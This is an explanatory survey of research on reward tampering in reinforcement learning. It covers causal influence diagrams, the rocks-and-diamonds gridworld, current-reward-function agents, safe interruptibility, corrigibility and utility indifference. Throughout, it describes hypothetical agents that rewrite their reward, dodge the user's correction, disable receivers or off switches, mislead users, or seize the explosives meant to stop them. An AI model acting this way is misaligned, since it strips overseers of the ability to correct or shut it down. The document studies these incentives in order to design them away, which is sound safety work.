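# Redesigning agents so that they gain nothing by tampering with their reward, and the incentives each redesign leaves behind

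## How a causal diagram shows a reason to tamper with reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward, a number it receives as it acts. A chess agent gets reward for winning, and a factory robot might get it for assembling parts correctly. Designers choose the reward so that an agent maximizing it will also do the intended task. A program on a nearby computer usually calculates the reward from sensor data, and users may revise or retrain that program. This process is part of the world the agent acts in, and an agent that can interfere with it may collect more reward that way than by doing its task. Researchers call such interference reward tampering.

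*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives real and imagined examples of reward tampering. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to raise its score directly. In a 1954 experiment, rats could press a button to activate an electrode in their brain's pleasure centre. They became addicted to the button and forgot to eat and sleep. In an imagined case, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward.

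Tampering differs from the more familiar trouble of a badly written reward. An agent that racks up points through a loophole in the scoring rule leaves the rule as it found it. A tampering agent changes the rule, or the human feedback that trains the rule, or the information on which the rule bases its verdict. (Corrupting the information, or input tampering, calls for remedies of its own.)

One family of remedies leaves the reward machinery in place and changes the quantity the agent maximises, so that tampering no longer raises it. Intuition is unreliable for judging whether a given change achieves this. From 2019 on, a group of researchers, many of them at DeepMind, developed a way to check it with a causal diagram.

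### Drawing a decision problem

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem, with a node for each variable and arrows that never form a loop. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for utilities (the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximises), and round nodes, called chance nodes, for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X can causally influence Y. Arrows into a decision node are dotted and show what the agent knows when it decides.

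*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the square and the person's fitness is the diamond. Physical activity is a round node with one arrow to fitness, because the best calorie intake depends on activity, and another to the step count on a fitness tracker. Only the step count has a dotted arrow to the recommendation. The system would do better if it could observe physical activity directly, but it has to use the step count as a proxy.

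A graph of this kind shows which variables may depend on which, but does not specify any probabilities. A full model also gives each non-decision node a probability distribution conditional on the nodes with arrows into it. The agent supplies the policy, a rule for choosing an action given what it observes. Any conclusion that follows from the graph alone therefore holds whatever the probabilities are.

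Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, whose diagram repeats one pattern at each time step. At time t, the agent sees the world's state S_t and takes action A_t, so a dotted arrow runs from S_t to A_t. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state, S_(t+1), so solid arrows run from both to S_(t+1). Each state also yields a reward R_t, drawn as a diamond with a solid arrow from S_t. Three time steps are enough to show everything of interest.

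A diamond need not match any physical signal. For example, a system whose parameters are frozen after training may no longer receive any reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls the utility of such a system a kind of fiction, but one that helps predict its behaviour, because the system still acts as if it were maximising the reward it had in training.

### When the agent has a reason to influence something

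*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants the students to do well in a test. The decision affects attendance, which affects the test results. Illness and the number of graduate students in the class also affect attendance, but the lecturer can't change either. The lecturer also knows the reviews of a recent paper, which the decision can't change and which don't affect the test. Attendance and test results are therefore the only things the lecturer has a reason to control.

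An agent has an incentive to control a variable only if it can influence the variable and that influence affects its utility. An earlier definition required only that the agent would benefit from controlling the variable if it could. Under that definition, Carey and colleagues observe, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so.

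The concept that includes both halves is the instrumental control incentive, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define with a nested counterfactual. Let D be the decision, U the total utility and X some other variable. Write X_d for the value X would take if the decision were d. Then U_(X_d) is the utility that would result if X took that value while everything else responded to the decision the agent actually made. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, in some situation o that it can observe, and under every optimal policy, there is a decision d for which

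E[U_(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Less formally, if the agent could pick d purely for its effect on X, with no other consequences, would the choice matter to its utility?

A graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, runs from D through X to a utility node. The "only if" direction has a short proof. If no path leads from D to X, then X keeps its value whatever the agent decides, so X_d equals X. If no path leads from X to a utility node, then changing X does not change U. In both cases the two expectations above are equal, so there is no incentive.

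A missing path rules out an incentive, but the presence of a path shows only that an incentive is possible. For any graph that contains such a path, some choice of probabilities makes the incentive real, but the system being studied may have different ones. A variable can have an arrow into it and still not depend on the variable the arrow comes from. For example, if a reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, an agent may be able to alter it, and the diagram will contain the path, but the agent would gain nothing from the change.

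The criterion has other limits, which also apply to everything built on it. The graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is. It also has to be correct, so someone has to know the causal relationships, although many of them follow from how the designers set up the agent and its objective. If the path is missing, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on X, but every optimal policy might still change X as a by-product of something else.

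The theorem covers diagrams with a single decision, but choosing a whole policy for a Markov decision process counts as one decision. When a diagram shows the steps separately, Everitt and colleagues add a rule for reading it. If every path from a node to a reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the node is to make it more informative about something else.

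### A reward function that can change

The ordinary diagram of a Markov decision process cannot show tampering with the reward function, because it treats that function as fixed. To show it, Everitt and colleagues give the function a node of its own at each time step. They write the implemented reward function, the one that actually computes the reward, as a parameter θ_t, so that the agent receives

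R_t = R(S_t; θ_t).

The intended reward function, which would encourage the task the designers want, has its own parameter, θ_int. It gives the state S_t a reward of R(S_t; θ_int), which may be quite different from the reward the implemented function gives. The implemented function's parameter, θ_t, can change at each step. Its next value, θ_(t+1), depends on θ_t, θ_int, the state S_t and the action A_t. It depends on θ_int because users who correct the implemented function have the intended task in mind.

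The agent's first action can now affect reward by more than one route. In the path A_1 → S_2 → R_2, the agent changes the world and the reward function scores the result. The path A_1 → S_2 → S_3 → R_3 works the same way, but the reward comes a step later. These paths are harmless, and all the agent's useful work goes through them. In the path A_1 → θ_2 → R_2, the agent changes the reward function itself, and through A_1 → θ_2 → θ_3 → R_3 it continues to benefit from that change. Updates to the reward function also depend on the state, so the agent can use the path A_1 → S_2 → θ_3 → R_3, arranging the world to alter or prevent the next update. Feedback tampering works this way, with the agent influencing the people or data that train the reward function. The user benefits from states of the world and hardly ever from the value of θ itself, so an agent that gains reward by influencing θ is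 generally not being rewarded for something the user wanted.

An agent can influence θ without tampering, for example by reporting to its user, who then corrects its reward function. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering as influencing the implemented reward function by making a condition fail that the user assumes will hold, such as that the agent does not edit the source code or interfere with the feedback. This definition relies on a judgement from outside the mathematics. One could make θ part of the state again and get an ordinary Markov decision process with exactly the same behaviour, but nothing in the formalism would then distinguish tampering from doing the task.

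### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues try out each of their designs on one small example, a grid where the agent walks from cell to cell and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The user wants diamonds and no rocks in one part of the grid, the goal area, so the intended reward at each time step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks there.

The implemented reward function has two parameters, θ_diamond and θ_rock, each of them either +1 or −1:

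R_t = θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in goal area).

The reward function is wrong at the start. It rewards rocks instead of diamonds, with θ_rock set to +1 and θ_diamond to −1. Three cells can change these parameters. One is the user's tile. When the agent steps on it, the user sets both parameters to their intended values, −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds. The other two cells each represent one parameter, which flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its cell. The user assumes that the agent does not walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles.

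The grid holds one diamond and two rocks. Once the objects are in place, the agent's main options give it the following rewards at every time step.

| What the agent does | θ_rock | θ_diamond | Reward received | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then brings in the diamond | −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Walks around the user, then brings in both rocks | +1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both parameters to +1, then brings in everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

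A standard agent chooses the bottom row. It predicts the total reward it would receive under each available policy and follows the policy with the highest total. Its predictions use whatever reward function will be in force at the time, so a policy that begins with a detour over a parameter tile gets a higher total. The procedure doesn't distinguish between reward from moving a diamond and reward from flipping a switch. An agent with no access to the switches would still have a reason to break the user's conditions, because two rocks under the uncorrected function give more reward than one diamond under the corrected one.

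The problem can arise even when the reward function starts out correct. The version of the game in DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, a collection of small test environments, starts with the correct values and has no user tile. Its main level has three rocks and one diamond. An honest agent can earn 1 per step there. An agent that flips the rock switch and brings in everything earns 4, while the hidden score that measures the real task falls to −2.

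*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a variant in which words on the grid state the reward rule and the agent can push the words around. A standard reinforcement learning agent trained on it quickly learned that rewriting the rule gave more reward than collecting diamonds. Judged by reward alone, it looked like the better agent, and only a separate count of the diamonds revealed the tampering.

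### Cutting a path

An agent has an incentive to tamper only if the diagram has a path from its action to θ and on to its utility. A designer can remove the incentive by breaking either part of the path.

Breaking the path at the near end means removing the agent's influence over the reward function, for example by isolating the function on a secure machine or encrypting it. In the gridworld, a wall around the two parameter tiles would not be enough, because the agent would still walk around the user and bring in the rocks. An adequate defence would have to block every improper route to θ while leaving the user able to correct it. Everitt and colleagues do not expect such defences to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) similarly write in *REALab* that the common assumption of secure feedback may be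 unrealistic where agents are embedded in the world and can corrupt human supervisors as well as code.

In this literature, "cutting a path" means breaking it at the far end, so that the agent can still influence the parameters but gains nothing by doing so. The parameter tiles stay on the grid and still flip the parameters when the agent steps on them, but the designers rewrite the quantity the agent maximises so that the flip no longer raises it.

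Everitt and colleagues' *Agent Incentives* describes a recommender system that picks posts for a user and gets reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the opinions. It may push posts that stir strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The proposed redesign instead rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts still change the user's opinions, but changing them no longer increases the system's reward. The system still has a reason to show posts the user would like, since that raises the predicted clicks. If the click model's training data already reflect opinions that earlier posts have shifted, the causal path from posts through opinions to reward returns, so the designers might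 train the model to predict how each post would do if the user saw that post alone.

This approach has the advantage that it does not rely on safeguards the agent might find a way around. A more capable agent is better at finding ways to achieve its objective, but if tampering does not help achieve that objective, greater capability gives the agent no reason to tamper. The agent can still influence its reward parameters, however, and may flip one as a side effect of crossing the tile on its way to a rock. The argument also applies only to the objective the designers train for. Everitt and colleagues set aside the separate problem of whether training produces a model that pursues that objective.

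One way to rewrite the objective is to make the agent evaluate future states with its current reward function. At time k, such an agent adds up R(S_t; θ_k) over the coming steps, whereas a standard agent adds up R(S_t; θ_t). Because θ_k was set before the agent chose its action, the causal diagram has no arrow from the action to θ_k. But when the reward function later changes, the agent's aims change with it, and the agent may undo its earlier work.

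Another edit makes the utility depend on a fixed fact outside the agent's influence, such as θ_int. The agent has to learn this fact from evidence, which it can still affect. Everitt and colleagues warn that such hidden variables are harder to specify and take more computation to use.

A designer can also substitute a counterfactual value, the one a variable would have had in other circumstances. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* illustrates this with a system that answers questions about the future. If enough people trust its prediction that a company's stock will be worthless in a week, the prediction may bankrupt the company and so come true. To prevent this, the designer can score each answer by what would have happened if nobody had read it. The diagram then contains an actual world and a hypothetical one, and the reward depends on the hypothetical world,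 which the answer cannot affect.

The remaining edit drops later rewards from the objective, so that the agent chooses each action only for its immediate reward. This removes every path that takes more than one time step to reach a reward, including A_1 → θ_2 → θ_3 → R_3 and the slow route through the user's next update. It leaves A_1 → θ_2 → R_2, where tampering raises the immediate reward, so a design that relies on short-sightedness also needs a way to prevent the agent from tampering with that reward.

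## Judging every future by the reward function in force now

At time k, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

R(S_(k+1); θ_(k+1)) + R(S_(k+2); θ_(k+2)) + … + R(S_m; θ_m),

where m is the last time step. Current-reward-function optimisation changes only the parameters in this sum. The agent scores every predicted state with the reward function it has at the moment of choosing:

R(S_(k+1); θ_k) + R(S_(k+2); θ_k) + … + R(S_m; θ_k).

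In the diagram for the agent's first action, the edit replaces the arrows θ_2 → R_2 and θ_3 → R_3 with arrows from θ_1 to both rewards. The action A_1 can still change θ_2 and θ_3, but these changes no longer affect the score of any given state. This removes the paths A_1 → θ_2 → R_2 and A_1 → θ_2 → θ_3 → R_3, as well as the feedback tampering path, A_1 → S_2 → θ_3 → R_3. The only parameter that still affects these rewards is θ_1, which the agent can't change because it comes before A_1.

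The agent must be able to apply the reward function to states it only imagines, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives rewards only for the states it visits. Everitt and colleagues call this ability query access. They expect most model-based algorithms, which plan by simulating the future, to be fairly easy to convert to this design, and say model-free algorithms may be harder. Their experiment, on the grid with the movable reward words, nevertheless used a model-free agent. It learned one estimate of how many rocks would end up in the goal area and another for diamonds, and it pursued whichever the current rule rewarded. This agent left the rule alone and collected diamonds much better than the standard agent did. However, it could switch to collecting rocks if it pushed the reward word by accident.

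### From Gödel machines to three kinds of agent

The design goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter the problem. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements. It carries out a rewrite only after proving that switching now gives higher utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search. The utility function is part of the code, so the machine can replace that too, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old function. A function that gives every outcome the maximum score would normally fail this test, because a machine that adopted it would have no reason to work and would achieve little by the old measure.

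*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), by Bill Hibbard, contains a related proof that an agent judging the future by its present utility function has an optimal policy under which it never modifies itself. It might still have other optimal policies under which it does. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Everitt, Filan and colleagues, closed this gap for one kind of agent and showed that it remains open for another. The paper compares three agents, each of which chooses an ordinary action at each step, along with the utility function or policy that its next self will have. The model deliberately exaggerates the agents' powers by letting them make any modification at any time, so that a guarantee proved there also covers less capable agents.

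| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects future actions to come from | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either policy | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving to enjoy its reward |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | Avoids it | Resists correction |

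One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1, the maximum, whatever happens on the board. A hedonistic agent does best by submitting the command, since it then expects a utility of 1 at every future step. A realistic agent does not submit it, because it judges the future by its current utility function, and a later self that was satisfied with any move would win fewer games.

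The proof for the realistic agent works one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers handing over to a later self that would, after some possible observation, act badly by the present utility function. Because the agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability, handing over has lower expected utility than keeping the present policy, so an optimal agent does not do it. The same reasoning applies to each later self in turn. A realistic agent following any optimal policy therefore makes only harmless modifications to itself. The designers need not add a penalty for self-modification, and the agent can still replace its code with a faster version that acts the same way.

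The ignorant agent leaves self-modification out of its predictions. It therefore assigns the same value to two policies that act alike and differ only in how they change its future self. It has no reason to prefer the safe policy, so it might wreck its own circuitry while doing something useful.

Neither result protects the information that the utility function receives. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic chess agent might still alter the chessboard program so that it gives a high reward for games the agent has not won.

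### Aims that change along the way

An agent that uses θ_1 at time 1 and θ_2 at time 2 may undo its own work. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, it might push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, clear them out to make room for diamonds. This behaviour is time-inconsistent, meaning that a plan that was optimal when the agent made it is no longer optimal later.

Some common ways of giving less weight to later rewards also make an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that it changes its plan as time passes. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) showed that an agent that knows it is inconsistent still has a rational policy. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) distinguishes two ways of planning under time-inconsistency. A pre-committer looks for the plan that is best overall, while a sophisticated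 agent looks for an equilibrium among its present and future selves, in which each self does the best it can given what the later ones will do.

Current-reward-function optimisation leaves the same choice open, since it fixes how the agent scores future states but not what the agent assumes about its own later actions. A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) takes into account that its later self may pursue a different reward function, as a sophisticated agent would. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its later self will keep pursuing the present one. At each step it makes the plan a pre-committer would make, but it cannot bind its later self to that plan, so it takes one action and then plans again. In the terms of the 2016 paper, the TI-considering agent is realistic and the TI-ignoring agent is ignorant.

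### Planning for a later self with other aims

The diagram for a TI-considering agent treats each action as the choice of a separate agent. Agent 1 chooses A_1 to maximise reward under θ_1, and agent 2 chooses A_2 to maximise reward under θ_2. One path in this diagram runs

A_1 → θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3,

where R_3 is the reward that θ_1 gives to S_3. If a single agent with a single objective made both choices, a path through its own later action would give it at most a reason to gather information. Here A_2 may serve a different objective, so agent 1 has a reason to influence what that objective is. It can align agent 2 with its own aims by keeping θ_2 the same as θ_1.

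The agent plans by backward induction, which starts with the last decision. For every state and reward parameter that might then hold, the agent finds the action that the parameter rates best. It then moves back one step at a time. For every state s_k, parameter θ_k and action a_k, it computes

Q(s_k, θ_k, a_k) = E[R(S_(k+1); θ_k) + … + R(S_m; θ_k) | s_k, θ_k, a_k, later policies].

The agent has already found the later policies, each optimized for the reward parameter that will be in force at its own time. The score uses θ_k throughout. When the calculation reaches the present, the agent takes the action with the highest Q. It therefore needs a model that predicts its future reward parameters as well as future states.

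Stephen Omohundro made an informal version of this argument in 2008, holding that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goal because the goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system pursue it too. The 2016 theorems show that the argument requires the agent to foresee how changing its goal would affect its later behaviour, and to judge that behaviour by the goal it has now. The ignorant agent fails the first condition and the hedonistic agent fails the second.

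To preserve its reward function, agent 1 only needs every policy that is optimal under θ_2 to be optimal under θ_1 as well, so the rewards themselves can change. Doubling every reward in θ_2, for example, would change none of agent 2's decisions.

The motive to preserve θ leads an agent to guard its reward function against accidents and intruders, but also against people who want to fix a bad one. Everitt and colleagues add that if the designers intended the utility function to improve as the agent learned more, a realistic agent has a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns. They say it may also remove its tendency to explore, because trying unfamiliar actions typically lowers its expected utility.

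### Planning as if nothing will change

In the diagram for a TI-ignoring agent, one agent takes every action. It chooses A_1 as if it would also choose A_2 to maximise reward under θ_1, without observing θ_2. No directed path leads from θ_2 to a reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on θ_2. The state S_3 is hypothetical, because the actual agent at time 2 will use θ_2 and may act differently.

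The algorithm is simpler than backward induction. For each available policy, the agent predicts the states it would reach by following that policy to the end, and scores those states with θ_k. It takes the first action of the best-scoring policy and repeats the procedure at the next step with whatever parameter is in force by then. It never has to predict a future reward parameter. Its drawback is that it maximises the total reward of a future that may never happen. Designers therefore cannot simply train it to maximise the totals it achieves in practice, because changes to θ along the way affect those totals.

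The idea of ignoring future interference comes from research on how to stop a robot that is still learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing. The robot comes to favour staying indoors because it has learned to treat the human's interventions as part of the task.

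In Orseau and Armstrong's remedy, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another, such as stopping all motion, so the agent does not see the interruption as an event in the world. The learning rule must also lead the agent towards the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They call an agent safely interruptible if its learning rule still does this as interruptions in the chosen situations become almost certain. The probability of interruption has to rise gradually, because an agent always interrupted in some situation could never try its other actions there.

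An agent that maximises the reward it actually gets can fail the test. The paper shows this with a two-state task in which each later reward counts for half as much as the one before it. Staying in the first state earns 0.9 per step, for a total value of 1.8. Moving to the second state and staying there earns 1 per step, for a total of 2, but the value falls below 1.75 if interruptions occur there at least half the time. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

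Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is already safely interruptible. It estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow, so interruptions do not bias its estimates. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the action that actually follows, so interruptions lower its estimates for the situations where they happen. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa use an action its own policy would have chosen.

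A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its reward function will not change, so it cannot prepare for a change. An agent that plans as if it will not be interrupted has the same weakness. Orseau and Armstrong consider a robot that people switch off every night at 2 a.m. The robot should not resist, but it should put its work in order beforehand. They leave this case open and suggest that it may need a completely different solution. Likewise, a TI-ignoring agent that expects a new task tomorrow will not leave today's work in a convenient state for it.

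### What each agent would pay to avoid a correction

Suppose the user plans to correct the agent's current reward function, θ_1. θ_1 assigns the future a value of 10 if the agent keeps θ_1 and 2 if the user corrects it, because a corrected agent will work towards something else.

A TI-considering agent predicts both outcomes accurately. Blocking the correction is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to it, so it will give up anything less than 8 to do so. It might take a long detour, disable the receiver that would pick up the correction, or mislead the user. If the correction has an even chance of coming, the agent expects 6 if it doesn't interfere and 10 if it does, so it will give up anything less than 4 to interfere.

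A TI-ignoring agent predicts 10 in both cases because it assumes its later self will pursue θ_1 regardless. Blocking the correction would gain it nothing, so it would not give up any reward to block it. Its prediction is wrong by 8 if the correction goes through, but that error removes its motive to interfere.

The agent places no value on keeping the correction possible either. Suppose the receiver has broken and repairing it would reduce the agent's reward by 1. The agent predicts a reward of 9 with the repair and 10 without it, so it leaves the receiver broken. If a shortcut would save 0.1 but crush a working receiver, the agent takes the shortcut. It is equally indifferent when θ_1 is correct and a hardware fault is about to corrupt it. A TI-considering agent would give up as much as 8 in reward to prevent a fault that reduced the value of the future from 10 to 2, whereas a TI-ignoring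 agent would give up nothing.

For Everitt and colleagues, the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that it lets the user change it. (Designers could also keep the agent's predictions accurate and pay it 8 in compensation when the correction goes through.)

Existing learning algorithms show the same trade-off. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses what happens when something overrides an agent's actions. This resembles a change of reward function, because in both cases the agent will later do something other than what it would choose now. Q-learning and the version of Sarsa that updates from its own policy's choices both ignore the overrides, like a TI-ignoring agent. The version of Sarsa that updates from the actions carried out takes future overrides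 into account, but not an override of its present action. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, take both into account.

Langlois and Everitt also trained these algorithms on two small grids. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but its moves then become erratic. Q-learning and the Sarsa version that ignores overrides left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms avoided the whisky but disabled the switch, so none of the four did the right thing in both grids. A designer could make Q-learning do the right thing in both by treating the effects of the whisky as part of the environment and the supervisor's intervention as an override, but this means deciding in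 advance which kinds of interference the agent should ignore.

### The assumptions behind the missing arrows

Everitt and colleagues claim that the only motive a TI-considering current-reward-function agent can have concerning its future reward functions is to preserve them, and that a TI-ignoring one has no motive to influence them at all. Both claims hold only if certain arrows really are missing from the diagram.

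| Assumption about the reward function | What it requires | Which agent needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Private | θ_t does not directly affect any state of the world | Both |
| Uninformative | Given the state and action, θ_t says nothing more about which state comes next | TI-considering only |
| State-based | The score for time t depends on the state S_t and not on the θ_t then in force | Both |

A reward function is not private if others can read it and respond to it. For example, a second program might inspect the agent's code and cooperate only if the reward function favours cooperation. The agent can then gain by rewriting θ_2, even when it judges the result by θ_1, because the rewrite changes what the other program does and therefore the state. The path A_1 → θ_2 → S_3 → R_3 gives both kinds of agent a reason to tamper. A reward function is also not private when it is a person's changing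 preferences, because the person acts on them.

If the reward function carries information about the world, a TI-considering agent may tamper with it to see how the user reacts. Suppose the user knows which of two routes is blocked, and the way the user repairs the reward function reveals which one. The agent could damage the function, watch the repair and then choose the open route. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to plan this, because it assumes that its later selves will not look at the later reward functions.

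The state-based assumption fails if the current reward function assigns a value to future reward functions. A designer might break it by adding a penalty for every change to θ, hoping to discourage tampering. The penalty would also apply to changes made by the user, so even a TI-ignoring agent would have a reason to prevent a correction. If the reward function made it the agent's goal to maximise whatever reward it receives later, the original incentive to tamper would return.

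In many settings, these assumptions will hold only in part. Everitt and colleagues suggest that designers judge case by case how far each assumption fails and with what consequences.

### Both agents on the grid

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent starts with a reward function that wrongly rewards rocks, and visiting the user corrects it. An optimal TI-considering agent avoids the user and the parameter tiles and brings in the two rocks, which earns 2 per step under the initial reward function. Under the same function, the standard agent's strategy of setting both parameters to +1 and bringing in everything would earn only 1 per step, because the diamond counts against it. Visiting the user would earn −1 per step, because the corrected agent would bring in only the diamond.

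The TI-considering agent therefore does not rewrite its reward function, but it still tampers with the function as Everitt and colleagues define tampering, because the user assumed that the agent would not walk around the user's tile. By the intended reward function, it scores −2 per step, whereas the standard agent scores −1. Removing the incentive to rewrite the function has made the outcome worse for the user, because the agent protects a function that was wrong from the start.

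According to Everitt and colleagues, an optimal TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor changes the parameter tiles, and it gathers diamonds as intended. This result depends on the layout of the grid. The agent starts with a wall on its right and the user directly below it. At first it heads for the rocks, and the shortest path to them crosses the user's tile. Going around would take two extra moves and delay the reward, so the agent steps on the tile, and only then begins to pursue diamonds.

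If the user stood in a far corner, the same agent would walk straight to the rocks, bring them in and never receive the correction. It would have no reason to seek out the user or to avoid them. The parameter tiles happen to lie in the opposite corner from the goal area. If one of them lay on the shortest route, the agent would walk over it and flip its own reward parameter.

The user's position matters because the agent has to go to the user to be corrected. If the user could change the reward function remotely, a TI-ignoring agent would accept the change wherever it was, unless something it had done for other reasons had cut the connection.

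## Paying the agent for what a correction costs it

If a correction would reduce the value of an agent's future from 10 to 2, as in the earlier example, designers can add 8 to the agent's utility when the correction goes through. Both outcomes are then worth 10 to the agent, so it gains nothing by making either more likely, even though the causal diagram still contains the path from its action through the correction to its utility. Researchers call this approach utility indifference.

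Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose motives its makers do not fully understand. Someone is ready to set off explosives and destroy the AI if it turns against them. The threat gives the AI a reason to seize the explosives first. If it valued being blown up as highly as a successful rebellion, its simplest plan for rebelling would leave the explosives alone. The makers can make it value the two equally without knowing what it wants, because they only add a correction to its existing utility function.

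### A fixed payment and an adjustable one

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use a shutdown button as a simple stand-in for correction. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, which includes repairing safety measures that break, or at least reporting the damage. For the button, they require five things of the agent's utility function:

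1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

In the model, the agent takes an action a_1, observes whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button, and then takes a second action. One utility function, U_N, describes the normal task, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if someone does.

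Suppose that working normally gives the agent a utility of 10 and leaves a 50% chance that the shutdown button is pressed. The agent can also give up 1 unit of utility to make a press more or less likely. The last three columns show the expected utility of each choice if shutting down is worth 2, if it is worth 20, and if the designers adjust the payment as described below.

| First action | Value if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Shutdown worth 2 | Shutdown worth 20 | Adjusted payment |
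|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 50% | 6 | 15 | 10 |
| Hinder the press | 9 | 10% | 8.3 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Provoke the press | 9 | 90% | 2.7 | 18.9 | 9 |

An agent tries to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button if it values shutdown too little, and tries to get them to press it if it values shutdown too much. Soares and colleagues consider the second case potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach the button might deliberately cause harm so that people press it.

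A fixed value of 10 would remove both motives here, but the value of carrying on changes as the agent works. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has a new reason to avoid shutdown. The designers therefore add a correction term, f, that depends on the first action. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S + f(a_1), where

f(a_1) = E[U_N | no press; a_1] − E[U_S | press; a_1].

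The first part of f gives the agent what it would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts what it expects from shutting down. If the agent works normally, it expects 10 without a press and 2 from shutting down, so f is 10 − 2 = 8. If interfering lowers the 10 to 9, f falls to 9 − 2 = 7. Either way, the agent expects the same utility with or without a press, so it would not give up even a little utility to change the chance of one. By the time of the second action, f is a constant, so after a press the agent chooses that action by U_S alone and shuts down.

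### Compensation and disbelief

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, distinguish compensating an agent when its reward function changes from making it act as if some event will never happen. Their example is a robot at a concert. It first works at the door, where it gives wristbands to guests it takes for adults, and later works at the bar. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's looks suggest the right age group two times in three. The robot loses 1 unit of reward each time it asks for ID. A human checks 1% of the guests it hasn't asked, and the robot loses 1 if the human has to correct its decision. At the bar, it earns 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one.

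If the robot maximises the sum of these rewards, it gives everybody a wristband to sell more drinks. This earns an average of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to guests who look like adults.

To compensate the robot, the designers add a one-off reward when it moves from the door to the bar:

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h).

Here h is everything the robot has observed and done so far, V*(R, h) is the most it could expect under the old reward function, and V(R′, h) is what it expects under the new one. The robot will get a reward of 1 at the bar for a guest with a wristband, so C is −1 for that guest, unless the robot has already incurred a penalty. For a guest without a wristband, C is 0. The robot no longer gains anything from extra wristbands, so at the door it decides by how the guests look, and at the bar it still serves everyone who has a wristband.

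The other method gives the agent a constant reward whenever some event Z occurs, and its ordinary reward otherwise. Since nothing the agent does affects its reward when Z occurs, it plans only for cases where Z doesn't occur. An agent that receives a constant reward whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds. In the robot's case, Z could be that no human checks the guest's ID. The robot then acts as if a human will check everyone, and gives wristbands only to guests it believes are adults.

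This second method requires an event whose probability the agent cannot influence. Random ID checks qualify, but a shutdown button usually does not, because people press it in response to what the agent does. In that case, a constant reward for being shut down is the same as the fixed payment that failed above. A constant reward also makes the agent indifferent to what it does after Z, so it would have no reason to shut down properly. Compensation avoids both problems because the amount adjusts to the agent's situation and the agent gets a new reward function afterwards.

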